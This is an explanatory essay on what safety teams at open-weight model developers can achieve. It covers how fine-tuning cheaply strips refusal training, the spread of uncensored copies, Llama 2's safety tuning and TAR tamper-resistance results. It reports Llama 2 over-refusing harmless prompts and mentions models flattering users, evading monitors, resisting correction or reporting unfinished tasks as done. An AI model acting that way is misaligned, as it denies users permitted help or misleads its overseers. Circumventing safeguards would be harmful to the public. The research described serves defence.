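# What safety work can achieve at developers that release open model weights

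## What changes for a safety team when model weights are public

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Most of their developers keep the training data and code private, so specialists avoid calling such models "open source". Other companies, such as Anthropic, keep the weights of their main models on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet.

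Publishing model weights has benefits, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Research groups that could never pay the hundreds of millions of dollars a leading model costs can study one and adapt it, for instance to a minority language, and organisations with sensitive data can run it on their own machines. The same access lets anyone retrain the model to remove its protections, and the developer cannot recall the weights. Developers of open-weight models still employ safety researchers, and people in the field disagree about how much of that work remains effective after release.

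### Weights, pretraining, refusal training and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that set those strengths. They hold everything the model has learned, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

A model's weights are mostly set during pretraining. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns most of what it knows at this stage, including whatever the training text contained about pathogens or breaking into computers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model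 Risk Management*, a survey in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, and developers use the same technique to turn a raw pretrained model into a usable assistant. Part of that work is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026), an explainer for policy readers, describes the result as a thin layer of behaviour on top of knowledge that stays in the weights. Someone who wants the model's help with a harmful chemistry request therefore only has to train it to answer again, without having to teach it chemistry.

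### What a downloaded copy lacks

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards, such as refusal training, work inside the weights. A company that hosts a model can also add system-level safeguards around it: filters that screen prompts and answers, monitors that look for patterns of abuse, and account checks that let staff identify customers and ban some of them. A person who runs the weights at home does so without these system-level safeguards, and the developer can't see what they ask.

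A developer that hosts its model can also withdraw a bad update. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to switch. Hugging Face can delete a dangerous copy from its site, which deters many casual misusers, but anyone who saved the file still has it.

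The difference between open-weight and hosted models' safeguards is smaller in practice than in theory. Customers have also overridden the safeguards of hosted models through the fine-tuning services that some companies sell, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. But the host can still close the account afterwards.

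### The argument that safety work is cosmetic

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal states so that its safeguards stop working. Tamper resistance is how much effort this takes and how much capability the model has left afterwards. The case against safety work at open-weight developers depends on the effort being low.

1. People with modest skills can remove a safeguard from the weights cheaply.
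2. The removal is permanent, because the developer cannot reach the altered copy to repair it.
3. One stripped copy serves everyone, because its maker can upload it for people who could never have made it.
4. A safeguard in an open-weight model therefore stops only people who were not trying to get past it, and building one leaves the danger of misuse where it was.

There is strong evidence that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Researchers stripped the refusal training from Meta's Llama 2 within months of its release in 2023. More recently, the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reported that a team from Canada, the United States and Switzerland had tested 21 popular open-weight language models and tampered with every one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's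 safeguards, so a defence can at best make removing them burdensome. Even when a model withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning (a step is one small update of the weights), they think an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether suitable training data would be hard to find.

Once weights are public, modified copies do spread. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models that people had modified to remove the safety training. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged versions in compressed formats that run on consumer hardware. Three accounts had made 52% of the repackaged versions. Because the repackaged versions are spread across separate accounts, formats and download sites, deleting an original leaves the model available.

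A harsher version of the argument is that safety work does harm. Casper and colleagues warn of "safety washing", which means presenting work as safety progress when it is not, and warn that developers might pass weak tests with superficial safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that durability tests can lead reviewers to overestimate how durable safeguards are. A safety team that provides this kind of reassurance may help a developer release a model that should not be released.

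The argument has weak points. Its claim about cost applies to safeguards that suppress knowledge the model still has, but much less to a model that never learned the dangerous material. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run or fine-tune, so they expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the risk from these models. The stripped models that 10a Labs counted fit this picture, since 41% of them have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop. However, at least one company already sells access to stripped models that it runs itself, which lowers this barrier. And because release is permanent and later repairs can't undo it, what the developer does before release matters more.

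### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model

The argument that safeguards are cosmetic depends on someone wanting to remove them, as in misuse, where a person sets out to do harm with the model's help. Safety teams also work on a model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving its user, cheating on a test or evading the people who monitor it. A hospital that downloads a model has no reason to remove the training that keeps it honest, so its copy retains that training by default.

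Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes unintentionally weakens a model's safeguards. Flaws that the developer missed also pass into every product built on the model, and no central update can remove them. For misbehaviour, the main effect of public weights is that the developer loses the chance to correct mistakes after release, so careful work before release is more valuable than it would be for a hosted model.

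The more serious form of misbehaviour is loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than hosting does. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* ranks AI takeover above misuse as a worry and argues that, other things being equal, open weights reduce the risk of takeover because they speed up safety research and make the public more aware of AI. This is a reason to discount the cosmetic argument only for readers who also worry more about takeover than misuse. Misuse is still the harder test of whether a safety team at an open-weight developer is worthwhile.

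### Four groups of users

Whether a safeguard is worth building depends on who will encounter it. Tse and colleagues sort users by resources, from ordinary people to organisations comparable to the developer. Intent also matters. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), a theoretical preprint on slowing harmful fine-tuning, distinguishes a "safety regime", where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security regime", where motivated attackers vary in skill and budget. Combining skill and intent gives four groups.

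Ordinary users run the model as the developer published it, often inside an app that someone else built. Some may try a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around refusals, but they do not change the weights.

Developers who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes usually want its safeguards to survive. Their models make up a large share of downloads. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 21% of Hugging Face downloads were of models made by fine-tuning another model on example answers.

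Misusers with little skill download a copy whose safeguards someone else has removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. These figures overstate this kind of misuse, because they include early models such as GPT-J, which never had refusal training, and download counts don't show what people used the models for. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications that use or recommend uncensored models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious; the rest could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes.

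Capable misusers can modify the weights to remove refusals, and can also add dangerous skills by fine-tuning on specialist material. Nobody has a reliable estimate of their number. Any one of them can supply modified models to less skilled misusers, so a defence that holds against beginners today may fail as soon as an expert uploads a copy with its safeguards removed.

### The work open to a safety team

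Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems under five kinds of work. The earliest is data curation, mainly data filtering, which removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining so that the model never learns it. They judge that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for simple tendencies such as toxic language, and they ask how far it can go where harmful and useful knowledge overlap, as in hacking and computer defence. The other data curation problems are how to filter across many languages, media and model sizes when developers may discover a mistake only after an expensive training run, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text.

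Tamper-resistant training tries to make safeguards hard to remove after pretraining. When outside teams attack them, the best methods withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the survey, Casper gave a lower estimate of a few dozen steps and perhaps a couple of hundred. The field needs more robust unlearning algorithms and ways to plant false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects. It also lacks a lasting defence for models that can use a search tool to look up what they do not know.

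Tampering evaluations measure how well such defences work. The main kind is the worst-case test, which evaluates the most dangerous version of a model that a capable misuser could make from its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, also treats harm under malicious fine-tuning as essential to any worst-case assessment. Developers often report both pre-mitigation risk, which a model would pose without its safeguards, and residual risk, which remains once safeguards are in place. The gap between them can be wide for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it shrinks towards zero if a capable misuser removes the safeguards. The worst case can even exceed the pre-mitigation risk, because the misuser may add capabilities. Casper and colleagues ask for common benchmarks, agreement on which modifications to simulate,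 a systematic way to find the attacks that matter, and methods efficient enough to check thousands of models.

Staged release widens access step by step, for example from a monitored service to vetted users to public weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI did this with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, when vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. Partial forms of release still have open problems. A developer might keep some layers of the network on its own server, but it would have to stop attackers from reconstructing them and keep the service fast enough to compete. Tying a model to particular hardware, or encrypting it, remains unproven at scale.

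Provenance work traces what happens to models after release. Researchers want watermarks in the weights that survive modification, methods for inferring which models descend from which across all of Hugging Face, and computationally practical cryptographic proof that a developer trained a model as it claims.

Few developers report doing much of this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned data curation for safety, one (gpt-oss) described tampering evaluations, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or provenance. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may do work they don't document. They also think that private companies have limited incentives to do this work, so a researcher who joins such a developer may find plenty to do but little pressure from management to do it.

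A safety team can also try to influence the release decision, which the survey's technical list does not cover. Its main tool is the scaling framework, a developer's written rules on which test results require which safeguards or bar a release. Tse and colleagues propose such rules for open weights, with lower danger thresholds than for hosted models. Full release requires that the risk be broadly acceptable even if someone strips the model's safeguards or fine-tunes it maliciously. Models in a middle zone get only restricted or staged access, and a model that crosses a red line stays unreleased until a new evaluation clears it. Developers may reply that only the marginal risk matters, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing models and sources already allow, but how much weight that reply deserves is contested. Outsiders cannot tamper with weights that stay private, so the argument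 that safeguards are cosmetic does not apply to a decision against release, though that decision gives up the benefits of openness. Executives usually make the decision, and the safety team produces the test results and argues over what they mean.

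## Llama 2: refusal training and what it still does after release

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and allowed companies to build products on it. It had given the weights of the first Llama only to researchers, case by case. Llama 2 included pretrained models, which had no safety training, and Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had fine-tuned for conversation. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the safety part of that fine-tuning in detail. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used the same method for its next generation of models. Meta published its last Llama model in April 2025.

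### How Meta trained the model to refuse

Meta did little for safety during pretraining. Touvron and colleagues left out some websites that held a lot of personal information but did not filter for harmful content. They wanted the models to stay useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and observed that models trained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer examples to learn safe behaviour later. Nearly all of Llama 2's protection therefore came from fine-tuning.

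Safety fine-tuning began with annotators writing prompts meant to provoke an unsafe answer. Each prompt combined a risky subject (crime, hateful or harmful behaviour, or unqualified medical or legal advice) with a style of attack, such as role play or a false premise. The annotators then wrote the answer the model should give, which dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risk and added useful information where possible. Meta trained the model to imitate these answers. After a few thousand examples, the model often wrote more detailed safe answers than the annotators did, so Meta stopped collecting written examples.

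It switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Annotators wrote a provocative prompt, read two answers from the model and picked the safer one. In 35% of the comparisons both answers were unsafe. Meta used the choices to train a safety reward model, a separate network that scores how safe an answer is. A second reward model scored helpfulness, because a single network has trouble learning two aims that sometimes conflict. During training, an answer to a prompt received one of the two scores:

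- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score in all other cases.

On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. The training procedure then adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. It also subtracted a penalty when the model drifted far from its starting point, because it could otherwise learn to produce answers that score well but that people dislike.

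Touvron and colleagues checked whether safety training made the model less helpful. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six versions with different amounts of safety data, from none to all of about 100,000 examples. The average safety score rose with the amount of safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. Meta's own reward models produced both scores, so this is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

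The last training technique was context distillation. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt, collected the safer answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. When the model already answered a prompt well, this sometimes made its answer vaguer, so Meta kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

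More than 350 people red-teamed the model, attacking it to find its failures. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights, and Meta used their findings in the next round of training. Meta tracked how many prompts each tester could write per hour that drew a violating answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. A practised tester needed about half an hour to break the model at first and a little over two hours later. Even then, a persistent person could get past the refusals in an afternoon without changing the weights.

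### What the training achieved before release

Meta then had human raters judge answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts on a five-point scale. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of its three raters gave it a 1 or 2. Depending on its size, Llama 2-Chat violated the guidelines about as often as ChatGPT and the open-weight model Falcon, or less often. Two other open-weight models, MPT and Vicuna, violated them more often. Falcon's rate was close to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat partly because Falcon tended to reply in a sentence or two, which left little room for harmful or helpful content. All the models had higher violation rates in conversations of several turns. Touvron and colleagues warn that the content standards probably favoured their own model, and they had tested its answers only in English.

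Two automated tests compare the models before and after fine-tuning. TruthfulQA measures how often a model gives an informative answer without repeating a common misconception. ToxiGen measures how often it produces hateful or toxic text.

| Llama 2 size | Truthful and informative, before | After | Toxic, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.3% | 57.0% | 21.3% | 0.00% |
| 13 billion | 41.9% | 62.2% | 26.1% | 0.00% |
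| 34 billion | 43.5% | 67.2% | 21.2% | 0.02% |
| 70 billion | 50.2% | 64.1% | 24.6% | 0.01% |

ChatGPT still did better on truthfulness, at 78.5%. The Llama 2-Chat figures are for the model as released, without further modification.

The training also made the model refuse some harmless requests. Touvron and colleagues found that it wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that they had worded to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet. A writer at Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, called the increase on these prompts "crazy". Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their safety tuning sometimes "goes too far".

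### The 34-billion-parameter model that Meta held back

Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes and released three. In a footnote, Touvron and colleagues say they were delaying the 34-billion-parameter model "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team". Pretraining that model had taken about 1.04 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one hour of work by one specialised chip), nearly a third of the total for the whole family.

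Meta does not seem to have ever released Llama 2-34B. The research organisation Epoch AI still lists the weights as closed in its model database entry, *Llama 2-34B*. But on 24 August 2023, five weeks after Llama 2 came out, Meta AI (2023) published Code Llama, a family of programming models that included a 34-billion-parameter size. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) explain in *Code Llama* that they started from the Llama 2 weights of the same size and trained them further on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly of computer code. The Instruct version then received more training, partly on Llama 2's safety data. Meta also published 34-billion-parameter versions without that last step.

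Code training changed Llama 2 34B enough that the original was hard to recover. In *Is this Llama-2 or CodeLlama-2?*, Haoxiang-Wang asked on Hugging Face about a model built from Code Llama. Its maker replied that they had tried to get Llama 2 34B back by training on ordinary text. The model's test scores had improved by a couple of points, but the maker concluded that a proper recovery would need far more computing power than they had.

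The footnote is early evidence that safety testing can delay a release, though it leaves out who made the decision and what the testers had found. The decision was also easy for Meta. Customers could already choose a smaller model or the more capable 70-billion-parameter one, so holding back the middle size kept no dangerous ability from the public. Five weeks later, Meta published weights derived from the delayed model. At most, the episode shows that Meta's testers could get a model postponed when they ran out of time and the delay did the company little harm. Meta faced a harder choice in 2026, when its safety tests led it to keep the weights of a much stronger model, Muse Spark, closed at first.

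### How soon the refusals came off

In 2023, researchers outside Meta cheaply undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 model. Their paper, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, criticised Meta for publishing a paper on safety that never discussed this threat. Qi and colleagues reported the same year that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the user means no harm.

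*Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on deceiving people who try to strip a model's safeguards, cites both results. Three years after those results, researchers are still looking for a defence. Some have tried tamper-resistant training, such as the TAR method. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* still described protections for open-weight models as immature.

Stripped copies have become more common since Llama 2. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of cybercrime, found that the number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Models built on the Llama architecture were the largest group, at about a quarter of the total. 10a Labs counted about 89 newly stripped originals a month up to late 2025 and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

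Llama has become a less important source of stripped models. Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new stripped models in early 2024 and for about half by 2026, most of them built on Alibaba's Qwen. OpenAI tested gpt-oss unusually thoroughly before release, but *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of stripped versions appeared afterward.

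According to the November 2025 update, modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### What refusal training still does for each group of users

Ordinary users benefit most, because they run the model as the developer published it. Someone who asks Llama 2-Chat about self-harm or a drug dose gets the behaviour that Meta trained, without having to install or configure anything. The same applies when a company offers an unmodified copy through a website or an app.

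Hosting companies can also add filters such as Llama Guard, a separate model, first published by Meta in December 2023, that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The Llama 3 team reported violation and refusal rates both with and without it. A company can adjust such a filter without retraining the main model, but it can also leave the filter out, so Llama Guard protects only the customers of companies that use it.

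Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety examples than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach comparable safety, and Meta found it harder to make the small model refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. People are most likely to run small models on their own machines, where nobody filters the output, so a safety team may do more good by improving the default behaviour of the small models than that of the flagship.

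The number of people who use unmodified or hosted versions is harder to estimate, because public counters record downloads and runs rather than users. The *codellama-34b-instruct* page on the hosting service Replicate shows 145,600 runs, but a single customer's program could account for thousands of them. The uncensored models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* made up less than 2% of the more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. This suggests that most copies keep whatever safety training they had, but a small share of models could attract a large share of use.

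Developers who fine-tune the chat model for harmless purposes inherit its safety training but may weaken it by accident. *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT for Factuality, Toxicity, Bias* (2024), which tested several models for safety, reports mixed results from early experiments with further fine-tuning of chat models. Developers who start from the pretrained model inherit no safety training, and Touvron and colleagues told them to do their own safety tuning first.

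Code Llama suggests a remedy, which is to do the safety training last. Rozière and colleagues started from pretrained weights with no safety training, trained them at length on code, and only then trained the Instruct version on Llama 2's safety examples. It scored much better on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias, though its coding ability fell moderately. Those examples were proprietary, so outside developers could not do the same. A safety team could help them by publishing its safety data, or a small set of examples to mix into any fine-tuning run. Attackers would learn little from good refusals, although the prompts would need checking.

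Misusers with little skill face refusals only until they find a published copy of the model with the refusals removed. Such copies are getting easier to find. 10a Labs identified 110 applications that connect uncensored models to the messaging service Telegram, where people can use them without installing anything. Hugging Face had labelled only 16.5% of the uncensored models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* as not suitable for all audiences, and the label does not prevent downloads. Refusals might still deter someone acting on impulse, but they cannot stop a person who is willing to search for an uncensored copy.

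Touvron and colleagues at Meta tested whether Llama 2 could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and described what they found as "marginal" and "mitigated". The mitigation does very little to stop capable misusers, because they can undo refusal training. The claim that the model could give them little help in the first place still matters, because it holds for every copy. It would not hold for a more capable model trained in the same way.

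Refusal training may also push people towards models stripped of their safeguards. Of the applications that 10a Labs examined, 37% were general-purpose chatbots, and some of their users plausibly wanted a model that refused less. If so, false refusals give people a reason to look for stripped models. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but the possibility supports the Llama 3 team's approach of tracking false refusals alongside violations and trying to keep both low.

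### Why honesty and controllability may last longer

People remove refusals because refusals stop them from getting something they want. Few of them have the same reason to remove honesty or controllability, meaning that a model follows the instructions of whoever is responsible for it and accepts correction. A company that runs a customer chatbot wants both. The benchmarking researchers mention an airline that was held responsible for a reimbursement policy its chatbot had made up. Even a fraudster who uses a model to deceive other people needs it to tell him the truth about its work. People who remove refusals therefore usually have reason to keep the model honest, and the copies that circulate should mostly remain so.

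Llama 2-Chat received controllability training that customers would pay for, so a business that downloads the model has strong reason to preserve its effects. Companies usually give a chatbot a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, such as to keep to a certain role, and early versions of Llama 2-Chat stopped following it after a few turns. Meta generated answers with the instruction attached to every user message, then trained the model to answer the same way when the instruction appeared only at the start. After this training, the model followed the instruction for more than 20 turns.

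This argument depends on incentives, so it fails where the incentives are different or where nobody notices the damage. Harmless fine-tuning could accidentally weaken honesty, as it does refusals. A company would soon notice a chatbot that invents refund rules, but it might not notice one that has become slightly more flattering or that reports unfinished tasks as finished.

Some companies would also prefer a less honest model. A companion app may earn more from a chatbot that flatters its users, and a shop may want one that oversells its products. Such a company wants the model to be honest with the company, but its customers need honesty too.

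Controllability does not help against misuse, because a model that reliably follows its operator's instructions is also a better tool for a criminal. Controllability helps prevent a model from acting against the people who run it. The incentives argument covers most copies in that case, which is enough when the harm adds up across many users, as with bad advice. It is not enough if one copy could do great damage, because a single person who wanted an AI agent to resist correction could train it to do so.

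The behavior that survives release is also only as good as the developer's original training made it. TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and even on that test the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat failed about a third of the time. A model could score well on it and still mislead its user about its own actions. Training for honesty is therefore probably a better use of a safety researcher's time at an open-weight developer than adding more refusals, if the team can measure honesty before release and check whether it persists after ordinary fine-tuning.

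## TAR: training a model so that its safeguards are hard to remove

Ordinary refusal training does not prepare a model for tampering. Meta's annotators judged the answers Llama 2-Chat gave at the time, and nothing in the process rewarded the model for staying safe after someone else trained it further. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, August 2024) proposed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which makes tampering part of the training. Most of the researchers worked at universities and safety organisations such as the Center for AI Safety, and none worked at a developer of large open-weight models.

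### How TAR works

The training has two stages. In the first, the developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard. To restrict dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues pushed the model's internal representations of dangerous text towards random noise and tried to leave its handling of other text unchanged. This safeguard only has to make the model do badly on the dangerous subject before the second stage begins, so it does not need to resist tampering.

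The second stage is a loop with a smaller loop inside it. Each round of the outer loop runs as follows:

1. The developer copies the current model and tampers with the copy, fine-tuning it for 64 steps as an attacker might. This is the inner loop.
2. The developer tests the tampered copy on dangerous text and calculates which change to the weights would have made it do worse.
3. The developer repeats this for other simulated attacks and averages the results.
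4. The developer takes some harmless text and calculates which change would best preserve the original model's ordinary ability.
5. The developer combines the two changes, applies them to the original model and throws the copies away.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds for dangerous knowledge and 100 for refusals. In symbols, the training looks for the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

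**λ₁ · E[ T(A(θ)) ] + λ₂ · R(θ)**

A(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack A. T is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model is still safe, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. R is the retain loss, which is low when the model keeps its ordinary ability. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each loss counts. The developer wants a model that is still bad at the dangerous subject after an attack, and still good at everything else if nobody attacks it. For biosecurity and cybersecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1, so resistance counted for more.

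The retain loss has two parts:

**R(θ) = E[ L(θ, x) + ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖² ]**

Here x is a piece of harmless text and L is the model's ordinary error in predicting the next word. The second part measures how far the model's internal activations on that text, h, have moved from those of the model at the end of the first stage, θ₀. This discourages the training from changing how the model processes harmless text.

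An exact calculation would trace the effect of the starting weights through every step of the simulated attack, which may not be feasible. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so the developer can apply the correction found on the tampered copy directly to the original. This approximation comes from meta-learning, a branch of machine learning that looks for good starting points for further training. TAR uses it to find a starting point from which an attacker's further training works poorly.

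The other choice concerns T. Earlier researchers had tried to maximize the attacker's training error, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that this hindered the simulated attacker only at the beginning of its run. They instead rewarded entropy, which is the tampered copy's uncertainty about the next word of a dangerous text. By the end of training, the simulated attacker made little progress at any point in its run.

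### What the first tests found

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model with 8 billion parameters, in biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge close to the dangerous material without asking for the material itself. Random guessing gets 25% right. They measured ordinary ability with MMLU, a general knowledge test, leaving out the subjects related to each domain.

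They then attacked the model with up to 26 variants of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where lower is better in the middle columns and higher is better in the last two.

| Subject | Undefended | TAR, before tampering | TAR, after (average) | Best rival method, after (average) | Ordinary ability, undefended | Ordinary ability, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
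| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

After tampering, the other methods lost most of their effect, while the TAR model still scored close to random guessing. The biosecurity row is the most informative because the undefended model scored highest there, so a defence had the most knowledge to suppress.

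TAR lowered the model's scores on tests of ordinary ability by an average of 10.6 percentage points, roughly a sixth of the undefended model's score. Users would notice a loss of that size. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off in their results, although their abstract describes the method as "preserving benign capabilities".

TAR did less to protect refusals. After tampering, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the original. The TAR model also scored lower on a test of conversation, at 6.3 compared with 8.1 for the original. The case for TAR therefore depends on its results for dangerous knowledge.

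Tamirisa and colleagues limited the claim to attackers who fine-tune the model. They also assumed that an attacker would not use a large fraction of the computing power needed for pretraining, since anyone willing to use that much could train a model without safeguards from scratch.

### How the claim narrowed

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, based on tests against 28 attacks. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR (2025), they tested against 26 attacks and claimed only that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps". There they also reported that resistance varied with the type of fine-tuning, and that the method was sensitive to which attacks the developer had simulated in training.

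Between the two versions, Tamirisa and colleagues found that one of the datasets meant to preserve ordinary ability was contaminated. They announced this on 14 October 2024 in *tamper-resistance* (2024), their public code repository. They trained a replacement biosecurity model, TAR-Bio-v2, and asked people to use it for evaluations.

The final paper thanks five researchers from Princeton and Google who had been re-testing the method. Their discussions may have contributed to the narrower claim, though the paper does not say so.

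Casper and colleagues estimate that even resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps would add little to the cost of an attack. Resistance to hundreds of steps deters people who give up quickly and helps the safeguards survive brief fine-tuning for other purposes.

### What happened on re-testing

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, also published at ICLR, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested the released TAR biosecurity models and RepNoise, a defence that another team had applied to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. For each defence, they used only the kind of attack that its developers claimed it could resist.

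Qi and colleagues began by repeating three of the original tests of TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the other raised the model's score on biosecurity questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran the tests, the scores varied widely between repetitions. The originally reported scores fell within their range, so Tamirisa and colleagues had not misreported anything. But the highest score in each test was above 60%, close to that of the undefended model.

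RepNoise fared similarly. The original paper had reported that a model protected with RepNoise still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In the re-test, the worst results under some of the original settings were almost as harmful as those of an undefended model.

Qi and colleagues also concluded that the methods had not removed the knowledge. The RepNoise paper had described its method as removing harmful information, and the first stage of TAR is a form of unlearning, which has the same aim. The first public TAR biosecurity model appeared to be guessing on the standard version of the test, but it scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues measured its knowledge in another way. If a defence only hides knowledge, an attacker may be able to recover it. Data filtering, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested in *Deep Ignorance*,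 instead keeps the knowledge out of the model from the start.

The replacement model, TAR-Bio-v2, did not have this weakness, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues found that TAR reduced the model's ability on a wider range of tasks than the original paper covered. The TAR model also complied with some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused. A safety team that adds a defence against one danger therefore has to retest for all the others.

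Re-testing only two defences can't show that the whole approach fails, and Qi and colleagues did not claim that it does. They credited both teams with early progress and thought such methods might still make attacks harder in some cases.

### How to state a claim about durability

Much of the durability study is advice on how to report such results. Qi and colleagues compare a model's safeguard to a burglar-proof safe. One common rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes. The rating tells a buyer what the safe resists and for how long, without implying that it is impossible to open. Qi and colleagues want developers to be as specific about safeguards, stating which changes to the model a safeguard is meant to survive and which ones they tested.

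They also warn against judging a safeguard by its average result across attacks. The first version of the TAR paper reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. The most effective kind of attack accounted for only 2 of the 28, so it barely affected the average. An attacker can choose the method that works best, so security depends on the safeguard's worst result.

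Qi and colleagues also recommend that developers repeat each test, since one run can be misleading, use attacks designed for the particular defence, and measure both safety and ordinary ability in several ways. They advise caution about the word "unlearning", because a low score on one benchmark is weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

Here is an invented example of a claim that follows this advice: "In the worst of 50 runs, covering five listed kinds of fine-tuning of up to 500 steps each, the model answered 38% of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 70% without the defence. The defence lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by four points. We did not test other forms of tampering." An executive could weigh that against the benefits of a release. It is less useful for marketing, which may be why some developers would prefer to call a model "tamper-resistant".

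Qi and colleagues also see value in weaker claims. A safeguard that survives harmless fine-tuning helps the many businesses that adapt models for their own use, even if an expert could still remove it.

### The wider comparisons of 2026

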